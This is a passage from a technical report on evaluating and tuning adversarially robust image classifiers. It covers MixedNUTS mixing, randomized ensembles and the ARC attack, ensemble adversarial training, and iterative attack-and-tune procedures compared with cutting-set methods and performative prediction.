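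So the mismatch was benign in the sense that tuning still beat not tuning. This doesn't show that Algorithm 1 found the best setting on its grid, and it doesn't change the 16.7-point bound on the regret.

### What preserved classes can and cannot guarantee

Bai and colleagues expected the mismatch to be benign because the classes were preserved, but the 16.7-point gap shows that preserved classes do not guarantee close values.

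Knowing whether a setting preserves the predicted class does not help with the ranking either. Nearly every setting on the grid does, so this cannot separate settings with small gaps from those with large ones.

If the predicted class never changes, the damage is limited because the designer can always recover the robust classifier's accuracy by raising α towards 1. A misleading surrogate can still make the designer lose some or all of the clean accuracy that mixing might have gained. The designer also has to notice the problem, because at the original α an attacker can still exploit every image whose margin is below the threshold.

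### What makes a benign outcome more likely

Tuning only three numbers and a mixing weight is unlikely to overfit to 1,000 images. But having few parameters doesn't prevent errors from tuning on the wrong perturbations. The adaptive-smoothing experiments with α showed that this can mislead a designer even when there is only one parameter to choose.

Bai and colleagues plotted the smooth CIFAR-100 objective over the whole grid. The range of s and c that worked well was narrow at small values of the exponent p but wide at larger values, where the objective is flatter. If the true objective is equally flat, choosing the wrong one of several good settings does little harm.

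However, the plots show only the surrogate, and a flat surrogate can make the choice of setting less reliable. Suppose 20 settings have surrogate objectives between 50 and 51, with gaps of 5 to 17 points between the surrogate and re-attacked objectives. Tuning would choose among these settings based on differences of less than a point, although their re-attacked objectives could differ by 12 points or more.

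**Similar optima across robust models.** Attacks on different networks produce different perturbations, so if Algorithm 1 chose similar parameters for every network, the choice would probably reflect something robust classifiers share, such as the shape of their margins, rather than the details of the stored examples. The nearly identical parameters that Bai and colleagues found for three CIFAR-10 models are some evidence for this, but most of those parameters lie at the edges of the main grid.

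A fourth CIFAR-10 model, a smaller network used to compare clamping functions, gave s = 2.59 and c = −0.75, whereas the others gave 5.0 and −1.1. The exponent was again 4.0. The differences in s and c may not matter much if the objective is flat, but they weaken the evidence for a shared optimum.

If examples made for the proxy work almost as well on the tuned model, the gap must be small. Robust models seem to share weaknesses. In *Defense That Attacks*, examples made on four small robust ImageNet models reduced the accuracy of eight larger robust models to 13.2% on average, compared with 48.1% for examples made on standard models. The perturbation limit was 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 value.

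Related models do not always share so much. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studied networks that compare two aerial or satellite images and label what has changed. Most perturbations lost more than half their effect on another network. The strongest transfer was between two networks with the same type of encoder (the part that extracts features from an image), where the effect was 26.6% in one direction and 12.8% in the other.

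The proxy and the tuned model in MixedNUTS are closer than any of these pairs because they share every weight. The nearest precedent is a single network at successive stages of training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made examples on copies of a network saved from the three epochs (passes through the training data) before the target version. They calculated ratios comparing the errors and the loss the examples caused on the two versions. Both ratios were above 0.93 for all three copies, and higher than for networks trained separately from other random seeds.

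Zheng and colleagues used this to speed up adversarial training. They carried each perturbation over to the next epoch and strengthened it there with a little more optimization. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch had produced examples as strong as those from 12 steps on a fresh image. Training took about two hours instead of 33, with comparable robustness.

Early in training, the weights changed so much between epochs that old perturbations became almost useless, so Zheng and colleagues periodically discarded the stored perturbations and started again. MixedNUTS is hard to place on this scale because its weights do not change at all, but its transformation changes the margins far more than one late epoch of training would.

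High average transfer would not be enough to show that the mismatch is benign. If the stored perturbation were still the worst one for 93% of the roughly 430 images that set the MixedNUTS threshold, a new attack could find lower margins for the other 30, and a few of those would be enough to move the threshold.

### When attackers can only transfer

So far, this report has judged the surrogate by the re-attacked objective, which assumes that an attacker can target the tuned classifier directly. If real attackers can only transfer examples from other models, the designer should tune on the examples those attackers would use.

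In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who can use any public model but cannot train their own or query the target many times. These attackers' examples stay the same whatever the defender does, so there is no circularity in training on them. The team trained a network on examples from a few public models and tested it against 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, the network was 62% accurate under the strongest transferred attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The PubDef network's accuracy on clean images was only about two percentage points below that of an undefended model.

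If a mixed classifier faces such attackers, its designer could make the examples once and measure the mixture's accuracy on them at every setting. The designer would then no longer need the margin threshold, which assumes that the attack completely fools the standard classifier. Transferred examples may often fail to do that.

The examples stored for MixedNUTS would not be a good enough sample, because they all come from one robust model. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a defender needs examples from varied source models, above all models trained in different ways. They considered four networks, each trained against examples from a different public model. A defender who chose among the four as well as possible could expect 73% accuracy against an attacker who also chose well. A single network trained on examples from all four sources scored between 90.4% and 96.3% against examples from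 each source.

Such results apply only to the attackers they assume. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, reduced the average success rate of attacks on network intrusion detectors from 41% to 3%, but made the attacks on a separate neural network. An attacker with access to the defended detector could succeed more often. Keeping the weights secret may not help for long, since *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that attacks made on several retrained copies of a detector succeeded almost as often as a direct attack.

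A designer who does not know which kind of attacker to expect can tune against both. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 training configurations, aiming to raise both clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. For a single network, the selected configuration scored 51% on transferred examples and 30% under Square, compared with averages of 8% and 28% across their earlier experiments. Its clean accuracy was 87%, five points below the average.

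A weaker threat model does not fit MixedNUTS itself, because anyone can attack the tuned system directly using the code and models that Bai and colleagues have published.

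## When tuning on the wrong attack does harm

In MixedNUTS, tuning on adversarial examples made for a different model still worked better than not tuning. But tuning on the wrong attack did harm in a randomised ensemble, which also combines several classifiers but answers each query with just one of them, picked at random. Researchers tuned the probability of picking each classifier against the wrong attack. The resulting ensemble was less robust than one of its own members, and its measured robust accuracy was about 20 points too high.

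### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, built their ensemble from two networks in four steps:

1. Train a robust network by adversarial training.
2. Attack it on the training images and save the examples.
3. Train a second network on those examples in the ordinary way.
4. Use a grid search to choose α, the probability of answering with the robust network.

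The method is called boosted adversarial training. An attack that fools one network should fail on the other, so an attacker who can't predict which network will answer should succeed only some of the time.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that a random mixture can beat any single classifier. Their theorem assumes a penalty λ for each image the attacker changes. When λ is small, the theorem covers only values of α above 1 − λ. The usual benchmarks have no such penalty, so λ is zero and the theorem covers no value of α below 1, which means it does not apply to the ensemble they tested.

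The results looked strong. With α at 0.8, the ensemble was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The robust network inside the ensemble is a fairer baseline, and it scored 46% on its own. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble scored 40% and the single network 26%.

Pinot and colleagues knew that an attack on a random system has to account for the randomness, so their PGD attack averaged the two networks' logits, weighted by probability, and followed the gradient of the resulting loss. They also tried an attack that averaged the losses instead. They restarted PGD from three random points, found that 200 steps did no better than 100, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. These checks can show that an attack optimises its objective well even when that objective is the wrong one.

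### Attacking a classifier that isn't there

The averaged attack has the wrong objective, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved for linear classifiers with two classes. Suppose member i has weights wᵢ and answers with probability αᵢ. For an image with label y, either +1 or −1, the gradient of the expected loss is

−y · (α₁λ₁w₁ + α₂λ₂w₂ + …)

where each λᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the member's confidence. A single linear classifier whose weights equal the sum in brackets would give the attacker the same direction. At every step, the attack on the ensemble is therefore identical to an ordinary PGD attack on this auxiliary classifier, which may not be a member of the ensemble.

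Dbouk and Shanbhag illustrate the problem using two classifiers whose boundaries lie in different directions from the image. The attacker can cross either boundary by moving straight towards it, but the averaged attack moves in a direction between the two and may reach neither.

For example, an image has two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, both zero, and its correct class is positive. One classifier computes the score x₁ + 1 and the other computes x₂ + 1, and each predicts "positive" when its score is above zero. The ensemble picks between them with equal probability. The attacker may move the image by up to 1.2 in any direction.

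| Perturbation | First score | Second score | Expected loss | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 0) | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 50% |
| (−0.85, −0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |

The perturbation in the second row has the highest expected loss of any the attacker can use, but it fools neither classifier. The one in the first row has a lower expected loss and fools the ensemble half the time. A better optimiser would only move the attack closer to the perturbation that fools neither classifier.

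The same averaged attack would suit a mixed classifier, which does average its members' outputs. If the two classifiers had equal weight, the average probability of the correct class would be 0.59 in the first row and 0.54 in the second, so the second perturbation would do more damage.

The attack can also get stuck. If the two classifiers have exactly opposite weights and the search starts halfway between their boundaries, the gradients cancel and the image never changes, even when a perturbation in either direction would fool one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag use this case to prove that the averaged attack can miss an adversarial example even when all members classify the original image correctly.

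Their alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it finds the direction to the nearest decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation, sized to try to cross the boundary. It then rescales the result to the perturbation limit and calculates how often the whole ensemble would be right. If the change makes the ensemble more accurate, ARC discards it.

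ARC therefore evaluates each change by the ensemble's accuracy, while the averaged attack uses an average loss. If the members are linear classifiers and all classify the input correctly, ARC is guaranteed to find an allowed perturbation that fools at least one of them, if any exists. It may not find the most damaging one. For neural networks, ARC treats each member as linear near the current image and repeats the procedure in steps, but has no such guarantee.

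### What the right attack found

Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the ensembles and chose α by grid search under the averaged attack, following Pinot and colleagues. They then attacked the chosen ensemble with ARC at the same α. The table gives robust accuracies for ResNet-20, a small network, on three benchmarks, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The ImageNet results use the larger ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 4/255 instead of 8/255.

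| Benchmark | Robust network, PGD | Robust network, ARC | Ensemble, averaged attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble seemed to be 15 points more robust than the single network but was about 5 points less robust. Part of that 5-point gap comes from using different attacks on the two models, because ARC is also slightly stronger against a single network. With ARC on both, the ensemble is 1.65 points less robust. Adding the second network raised clean accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

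So the choice of α did fairly limited damage to robustness. The measurement error was much larger, at 20.39 points. A designer who relied on that measurement could deploy the ensemble where 61% robustness is enough but 41% is not.

The result was similar for four larger networks on CIFAR-10. Their ensembles scored between 57.82% and 63.86% under the averaged attack and between 42.93% and 48.65% under ARC. Each ensemble scored lower under ARC than its robust member did under PGD.

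Random restarts made the averaged attack slightly weaker. The CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with one random starting point, and to 62.95% with ten restarts. Dbouk and Shanbhag attribute this to the same mismatch as in the two-classifier example, where a perturbation with a higher expected loss can fool fewer members.

When α was between 0.8 and 1, a much simpler attack that targeted only the robust network was more effective than any of the averaged attacks and would have given a better warning, although ARC was stronger still. Averaging logits instead of losses made little or no difference.

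### Why the best probability was 1

Tuning set α near 0.9, but under ARC the CIFAR-10 ensemble was most robust at α = 1, where it never uses the second network. The second network had trained on examples made for the robust network, so it resisted those, but its accuracy on examples made for itself was 0.00%.

The effect of α on such an ensemble follows from three kinds of image. On a share r of the images, no allowed perturbation fools the robust network. The attacker fools the second network instead, and the ensemble is right with probability α. On a share d, the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. If α is at least one half, fooling the robust network does more damage, and the ensemble is right with probability 1 − α. On the remaining images, one perturbation fools both networks. The ensemble's robust accuracy is therefore

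αr + (1 − α)d

Accuracy is linear in α between ½ and 1, so it is highest at one of those two values. Below ½, accuracy only falls. Mixing helps only if d is greater than r. The ARC results for CIFAR-10 imply a d of roughly 26% and an r of about 42%, so it is best to always use the robust network's answer.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that, for any two classifiers, either an even split is the unique best choice or using one classifier all the time is at least as good as any mixture. Choosing one classifier with probability 0.9 can therefore never be the only optimum, so a grid search that finds a single peak there has measured robustness incorrectly.

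The formula also gives a check that needs no attack on the ensemble. Since r and d cannot add up to more than 100%, the ensemble's robust accuracy at α = 0.9 was at most

0.9 × 45.66 + 0.1 × 54.34 = 46.5%

The two networks' separate PGD scores were therefore enough to rule out the averaged attack's figure of 61.10%. If the second network in the original experiment was equally fragile, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 48% for that experiment's ensemble, which Pinot and colleagues reported at 55%.

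ARC fails this check on SVHN. The robust network scored at most 49.01% there and the second scored zero, so no value of α could give the ensemble more than 50%. ARC's figure of 52.01% is too high because it missed some successful attacks. The ensemble's apparent advantage over the single network is therefore not evidence that mixing helped.

Zhang and colleagues independently broke boosted adversarial training in 2022. Dbouk and Shanbhag then used their theory to design BARRE, a training method that builds randomised ensembles about as robust as ordinary adversarially trained networks while using less computation per answer. Their theory suggests that an ensemble's members should be similarly robust, because mixing is less likely to help when one member is much weaker.

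### Members with deliberately different weaknesses

Some ensembles go further and train every member to resist the others' adversarial examples. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts with several ordinary networks and two images, such as a cat and a ship. It alters the cat image within the perturbation limit until one network's internal features resemble those it computes for the ship. That network now tends to label the picture "ship", although the picture still looks like a cat. The other networks then train to label the altered picture "cat", and each network takes a turn as the source of the altered pictures.

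This teaches the networks to rely on different features. The networks do not have to become robust individually, which helps the ensemble keep its accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities rather than proposing to choose a member at random, and they mainly wanted to stop attacks transferred from other models.

Dbouk and Shanbhag built an ensemble from three networks trained with DVERGE, each with a one-in-three chance of being used to classify an input. Each network was about 87% accurate on examples made for the other two but failed completely on examples made for itself. Under the averaged attack, the ensemble was 43.36% accurate, about as robust as a single adversarially trained network. Under the ARC attack, its accuracy fell to 14.88%.

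At 14.88% accuracy, an average of more than 2.5 of the three networks misclassify each attacked image. An attack on one network rarely fooled the others, but an attack that accounted for all three usually fooled at least two. Low transfer between members therefore shows only that an attack on one member is unlikely to find a shared adversarial example, not that such examples are rare.

The result doesn't contradict *DVERGE*'s claims about transferred attacks, because ARC has full access to the members. But a designer who judged each member by testing it on adversarial examples made for the other members would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

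### Training a whole network on other models' examples

Training on examples made for other models began as a solution to a problem in adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied networks trained on one-step attacks against themselves. Such a network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its gradients so that the attack finds only weak examples.

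They found the second outcome on ImageNet. An Inception v3 network trained this way misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made for itself. When the attacker took a small random step before following the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Examples made on this network were also weaker against Inception v4, which misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those made on an ordinary Inception v3.

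Tramèr and colleagues therefore added examples made on other networks with fixed weights to the training data. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own gradients. Stored examples have the same advantage in MixedNUTS. A setting that flattens the gradients makes a new attack less effective but doesn't change the saved perturbations.

The next table gives Inception v3's error rates. The last column shows the highest error rate across 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

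| Source of training examples | Clean images | One-step attack on itself | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The fixed networks clearly improved resistance to transferred attacks. But adding the third network lowered transferred error by only 0.6 points while raising error under direct attack by 13.3 points. A designer who compared the last two versions on transferred examples alone would choose the one that was much easier to attack directly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the drop in resistance to direct attack to the smaller share of training examples made for the network itself, which fell from a third to a quarter.

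Neither version resisted stronger direct attacks. Against attacks that used the random first step or several gradient steps, their error rates were similar to those of the network trained only on its own examples.

#### What the discrepancy bound covers

Tramèr and colleagues also adapted a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and then face another. The theorem limits the difference between a model's average loss on its training attacks and its expected loss under a future attack. With high probability, for every model in the class under consideration,

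difference ≤ discrepancy + 2R + a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows

R measures how flexible the class of models is. It also shrinks with more data, but the discrepancy does not. Any two models in the class agree on some fraction of the examples from a training attack and some fraction of the examples from the future attack. The discrepancy is the average, over the training attacks, of the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of models.

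The discrepancy is small if models rank similarly under the training attacks and the future attack. The theorem therefore formalizes the ranking test for a tuning grid. It also confirms that collecting more examples from the wrong attack cannot remove the error.

The theorem assumes that the future attack's examples come from a fixed distribution. An attacker with full access to the model makes new examples for each model, so the distribution changes with the model the designer chooses. The bound therefore suits transferred attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues present it as a result about attackers without access to the model.

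The discrepancy also measures agreement on predicted classes, not margins. If every setting on the MixedNUTS grid preserves the robust classifier's predicted class, all the transformed classifiers agree on every image and the discrepancy is zero, but the tuning objective can still shift by 16.7 points when the attack changes.

#### What happened next

An ensemble-trained network came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, with 95.3% accuracy on transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, which let competitors attack it directly. Most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. Another entry that built on the released network kept at least 53.6% accuracy on every attack, including those aimed at that network.

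To defend against attackers with full access, researchers came to rely on adversarial training with multi-step attacks on the network itself. They kept the older method, training on examples made for other models, for attackers who can only transfer examples. Sitawarin and colleagues returned to it in 2023 with a wider variety of public models.

Researchers who train an ensemble against direct attacks must still choose which model to attack. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, call this the "dilemma of decoupling". If each member trains on attacks against itself, the ensemble is never trained on the attacks that would damage it most. If all members train on attacks against their average, each is weaker alone and they tend to become more alike, which removes much of the benefit of having several.

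Hwang and colleagues avoided the choice by averaging weights instead of outputs. They trained one network, and at the end of every epoch they averaged its weights over the latest four epochs and continued training from that average. The network attacked during training was therefore always close to the averaged network they would deploy.

Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, this raised an 18-layer network's accuracy from 52.76% to 58.23% and a larger network's from 56.23% to 60.57%. Under a 10-step attack, weight averaging alone raised the smaller network's accuracy from 53.01% to about 56.1%, and training more often on images that the network got wrong added another 2.5 points.

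Hwang and colleagues also ran PGD for 1,000 steps, which lowered the smaller network's accuracy by less than half a point compared with ten steps. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be the result of stopping the attack too early. They did not report results under AutoAttack, so their figures may still be somewhat high.

### Warning signs before tuning

A designer can look for dissimilar weaknesses by attacking each member separately and testing every member on all the resulting examples. In boosted adversarial training, the second network did well on the robust network's examples but failed on its own. In DVERGE, every member did well on the others' examples and failed on its own. When Dbouk and Shanbhag combined networks that had each been adversarially trained independently, every member was about 62% robust to attacks that limit the total size of the change. The difference between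 ARC and the averaged attack was then relatively small. Combining the networks also had little benefit, since using eight added less than three points.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that standard PGD worked very well on randomised ensembles of ordinary networks with the same architecture, because its adversarial examples fooled every network. On a more diverse ensemble, 50 steps of PGD with five restarts left accuracy near 65%, while AutoAttack brought it slightly below the average robust accuracy of the individual members.

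The components of a mixed classifier also have very different weaknesses. MixedNUTS limits the harm because its margin threshold is set on the assumption that the attacker has already fooled the standard classifier completely. Tuning therefore cannot treat the standard classifier as robust just because it correctly classifies examples made to fool the robust one. That mistake made the second network in boosted adversarial training look useful.

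Another warning sign is a large number of parameters fitted to the proxy's examples, including any fitted before the grid search. Pinot and colleagues tuned only one parameter, α, in the grid search for the randomised ensemble, compared with four in MixedNUTS, but they had already fitted every weight of the second network to examples made for the first. By the time they tuned α, the second network had learned to do well on much the same kind of example that the averaged attack would produce.

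A proxy that is not part of the deployed system is also suspect. The averaged attack ran again at every α, so its examples were never out of date, but they were still wrong because no member of the ensemble computes the average. The problem is milder in MixedNUTS because its proxy shares every weight with the deployed robust classifier.

A proxy that differs from the real defence can still help an attacker find good examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested a defence that combines predictions with an unusual rule called CrossMax. Direct attacks made poor progress because the gradients were unhelpful. It worked better to attack a version that used a simple average and transfer the examples to the real defence, which reduced robust accuracy to between 20% and 30%. With more steps and a different loss, the attack reduced it to 11.3% on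 CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100. The averaged model was useful for finding adversarial examples here, but a designer should also attack the real system directly.

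## Closing the gap by attacking and tuning again

A designer who finds a harmful objective gap has four remedies. The table lists them from least to most computation, counting only attacks made after the original attack on the proxy model.

| Remedy | Attack runs | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep s, p and c, and reset α | 1 | α too low for the retention target | Poor choice of s, p and c |
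| Raise the retention target β | 1 per value tried | Robust accuracy of the mixture below target | Poor choice of s, p and c |
| Alternate attack and tuning | 1 per round | Poor choice of s, p and c | Overcautious margin threshold |
| Attack the whole mixture in every round | 1 longer run per round | Overcautious margin threshold | Limits of the grid |

None of these remedies makes up for a weak attack or for a small set of tuning images.

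### Resetting α

The designer already has the new bottom quantile q from the attack used to measure the gap, and only has to set α to 1/(1 + q).

One attack is enough because the transformed robust classifier does not depend on α. The mixture uses α only to average the two sets of probabilities, so changing α does not change the margins.

On CIFAR-100, the new attack lowered the threshold from 0.0142 to some smaller value. If that value were 0.007, α would rise from 0.986 to 0.993. This small increase would halve the margin at which the standard classifier can no longer change the prediction. The reset restores robustness but gives up about 2.7 points of clean accuracy, by the earlier estimate. Another setting of s, p and c might have kept more of that accuracy.

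### Tightening the retention target

The designer can also attack the finished mixture directly and measure its robust accuracy. If that is below target, the designer raises β, recomputes α from the stored margins and attacks again. On CIFAR-100, the mixture of Bai and colleagues kept 98.0% of the robust classifier's correct answers when β was 98.5%. The shortfall is half a percentage point, so 99.0% would be a natural next value for β.

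With about 430 surviving images, six margins may fall below the threshold at 98.5%, four at 99.0% and two at 99.5%. Only six thresholds are stricter than the one at 98.5%, and the strictest allows no margin below it. If robust accuracy rises with α, the designer can find the loosest threshold that meets the target by bisection, using at most three attacks. This works only if s, p and c stay fixed, because a new grid search at each β could pick a setting with a larger gap.

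Tightening β corrects a shortfall whatever its cause, including an unlucky sample of tuning images. Because the margin threshold is conservative, the mixture may also exceed its target, in which case the designer can lower α. But a designer who tries several values and stops at the first success may have succeeded by chance, and should confirm the result on other images.

### Alternating attack and tuning

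To correct s, p and c, the designer has to search the grid again using the new examples, attack the best-scoring setting, and repeat. The outcome depends on whether the designer replaces the old examples with the new ones or keeps both.

Here is an invented case with three settings and two possible perturbations, u and v. Lower losses are better for the designer.

| Setting | Loss under u | Loss under v | Worst loss |
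|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best setting is c. Suppose the designer starts with perturbation u stored and replaces the examples after every attack. Under u, setting a has the lowest loss. The attack on setting a finds perturbation v, under which setting b has the lowest loss. The attack on b finds u again, so the search alternates forever between a and b, the two worst settings. Starting at c would not help, because the attack on c returns either u or v, and tuning on that perturbation alone picks a or b.

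Now suppose the designer keeps both perturbations and judges each setting by the worse of the two. After the attack on a, the losses are 3, 3 and 2, so the search picks c. An attack on c finds no loss above 2, so the search ends.

When Bai and colleagues reran Algorithm 1 on the new CIFAR-100 examples, they carried out one round of replacement.

#### Why accumulation works

In MixedNUTS, the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image, so the designer keeps a growing list of perturbations for each image. For any candidate setting, an image's margin is the lowest margin that any perturbation on its list produces. Storage is not a problem, since a round on CIFAR-100 adds only about 430 images with 100 logits each.

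Let Sₖ(θ) be the objective at setting θ after k attacks, computed from these lowest margins, and let T(θ) be the re-attacked objective under an exact attack. Then, for every setting,

S₁(θ) ≤ S₂(θ) ≤ S₃(θ) ≤ … ≤ T(θ)

The reasoning is the same as for S ≤ T: adding a perturbation can only lower an image's margin, and never below its true minimum. Images whose answers change under a new attack must again stay in the calculation.

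Let Lₖ be the lowest value of Sₖ on the grid. Sₖ never falls at any setting as k increases, so Lₖ never falls either. Sₖ also never exceeds T, so Lₖ never exceeds the lowest T on the grid, which is the best objective the designer could achieve. Accumulation therefore gives a non-decreasing lower bound on that objective.

Suppose that the search now picks a setting θ that the designer has already attacked. If that attack found the worst perturbation for every image, then Sₖ(θ) = T(θ). The search picked θ because its Sₖ was the lowest, so

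T(θ) = Sₖ(θ) = Lₖ ≤ the lowest T on the grid

No setting beats θ, and the search can stop. With 512 settings, a repeat must come by the 513th search at the latest.

In the worst case, accumulation takes as many attacks as testing every setting. It should usually take far fewer, because perturbations found at one setting also raise the objective at similar settings. Ten rounds on CIFAR-100 would take about ten hours, compared with 22 days for the full grid.

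#### When to stop

The designer doesn't have to wait for a repeat. The regret of deploying the best setting attacked so far is at most the lowest measured T minus the current lower bound. An invented run might go as follows.

| Round | Lower bound | T of the new setting | Lowest T so far | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 6 |
| 3 | 59 | 63 | 62 | 3 |

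After round 3, the designer should deploy the setting from round 2. The remaining 3 points of the objective correspond to about half a point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and are about one standard error when the objective is measured on 248 clean mistakes, so further rounds would mostly fit noise.

A reasonable rule is therefore to stop when the search repeats a setting or when the limit on the regret falls below a tolerance chosen in advance. Before accepting the result, the designer should attack the winning setting once more with the strongest attack available.

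A weak attack doesn't invalidate the lower bound, since a real attacker could use any stored perturbation. But it makes the measured T too low, so the search may stop too soon. Because perturbations accumulate, the designer can check for this each round without a new attack, by recomputing the objective at settings attacked earlier. If perturbations made for another setting raise the objective, the earlier attack didn't find the worst case.

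#### Cutting-set methods

Engineers use the same procedure to design things that must work under uncertain conditions. In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) optimise a design for a finite list of scenarios, search for the scenario that is worst for that design, add it to the list, and optimise again. Each added scenario "cuts" the current design from the set of acceptable ones.

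One of their examples is an array of 40 antennas whose exact positions are uncertain. The array should receive signals from one direction and reject those from most others. A design for the nominal positions had a gain of only 0.0026 in the unwanted directions, but small position errors ruined it. The robust design had a gain of 0.205 at the nominal positions and 0.212 at the worst ones. The method converged in 20 rounds and had a very good design after 10.

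Mutapcic and Boyd also prove that the method always terminates for continuous parameters. Suppose every design so far has violated some constraint by more than a tolerance V, and the constraint functions change by at most G per unit of distance. A new design must satisfy the constraints that the earlier ones violated, so it lies more than V/G from each earlier design. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit in a bounded region, so the method must eventually stop.

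Their proof requires an exact worst-case search but not a convex problem. Convexity only makes the optimisation step manageable, and a grid search doesn't need it. The proof also requires constraint functions that change gradually, whereas the MixedNUTS objective jumps whenever a margin crosses the threshold. Using a finite grid removes the need for that condition.

Dropping scenarios slowed the method in a test problem with 50 variables, where Mutapcic and Boyd kept at most 250 scenarios and discarded the least violated. Progress was also more erratic, but the method still reached the optimum. Replacement drops far more, since it keeps only the latest examples. MixedNUTS's logits take up so little space that a designer has no reason to drop any examples.

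Exact worst-case searches exist only for problems with a suitable structure. *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) extends cutting-set methods to constraints built from products of linear and concave functions of the uncertain quantities. It uses branch and bound, which divides a problem into parts and discards those that cannot contain the answer. A deep network's logits do not generally have that form, so the designer of a mixed classifier has to rely on an attack that might miss the worst case.

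### Replacement as repeated retraining

Replacement also has a counterpart outside adversarial attacks. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) study models whose predictions change the data they later receive. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to repeatedly retrain the model on the new data and redeploy it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial attacks fit the same description, because the inputs respond to the model.

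#### When retraining converges

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < μ/ℓ

Sensitivity is the maximum distance the data can move per unit change in the parameters, measured by how far one would have to shift the old data to turn them into the new. As before, μ and ℓ measure curvature and smoothness, but the loss must now be strongly convex in the parameters (curving upwards) instead of curving downwards in the perturbation.

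Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sensitivity × ℓ/μ. If that factor is 0.75, ten rounds remove about 94% of the distance. Successive models stay closer together when the loss is more strongly convex or the data are less sensitive.

Without these conditions, retraining can cycle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0, although the best prediction is one half. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between −1 and 1 no matter how small the sensitivity is.

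The MixedNUTS grid search meets none of the conditions:

- **The settings.** The theorem needs a convex set of parameters, in which every point between two allowed settings is also allowed. The grid has 512 separate points.
- **The objective.** It is a share of clean mistakes above a quantile of the attacked margins. It stays flat until a margin crosses the threshold and then jumps, so it is neither smooth nor strongly convex. Nor is it an average of separate losses, because the threshold depends on all the attacked images together.
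- **The response.** A small change in s, p or c can make a distant perturbation the worst one, so the sensitivity may have no useful limit.

This doesn't mean that replacement will cycle on MixedNUTS, only that the theorem cannot rule it out.

#### Stable but not optimal

Even when retraining converges, it may converge to a bad model. The optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that the only stable model can be the worst one available.

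Their example works with simple numbers. Let θ lie between −10 and 10, let the loss be ½θ² − θz, and let the data respond so that z = 0.75θ. For a fixed z, the best θ is z itself, so retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 every round and converges to 0. But a model's loss on its own data is

½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²

This is 0 at the stable model and lower everywhere else, reaching −25 at either end of the range. Both μ and ℓ are 1 and the sensitivity is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies in full. Retraining fails because each round fits θ to fixed data, even though the data would change with θ.

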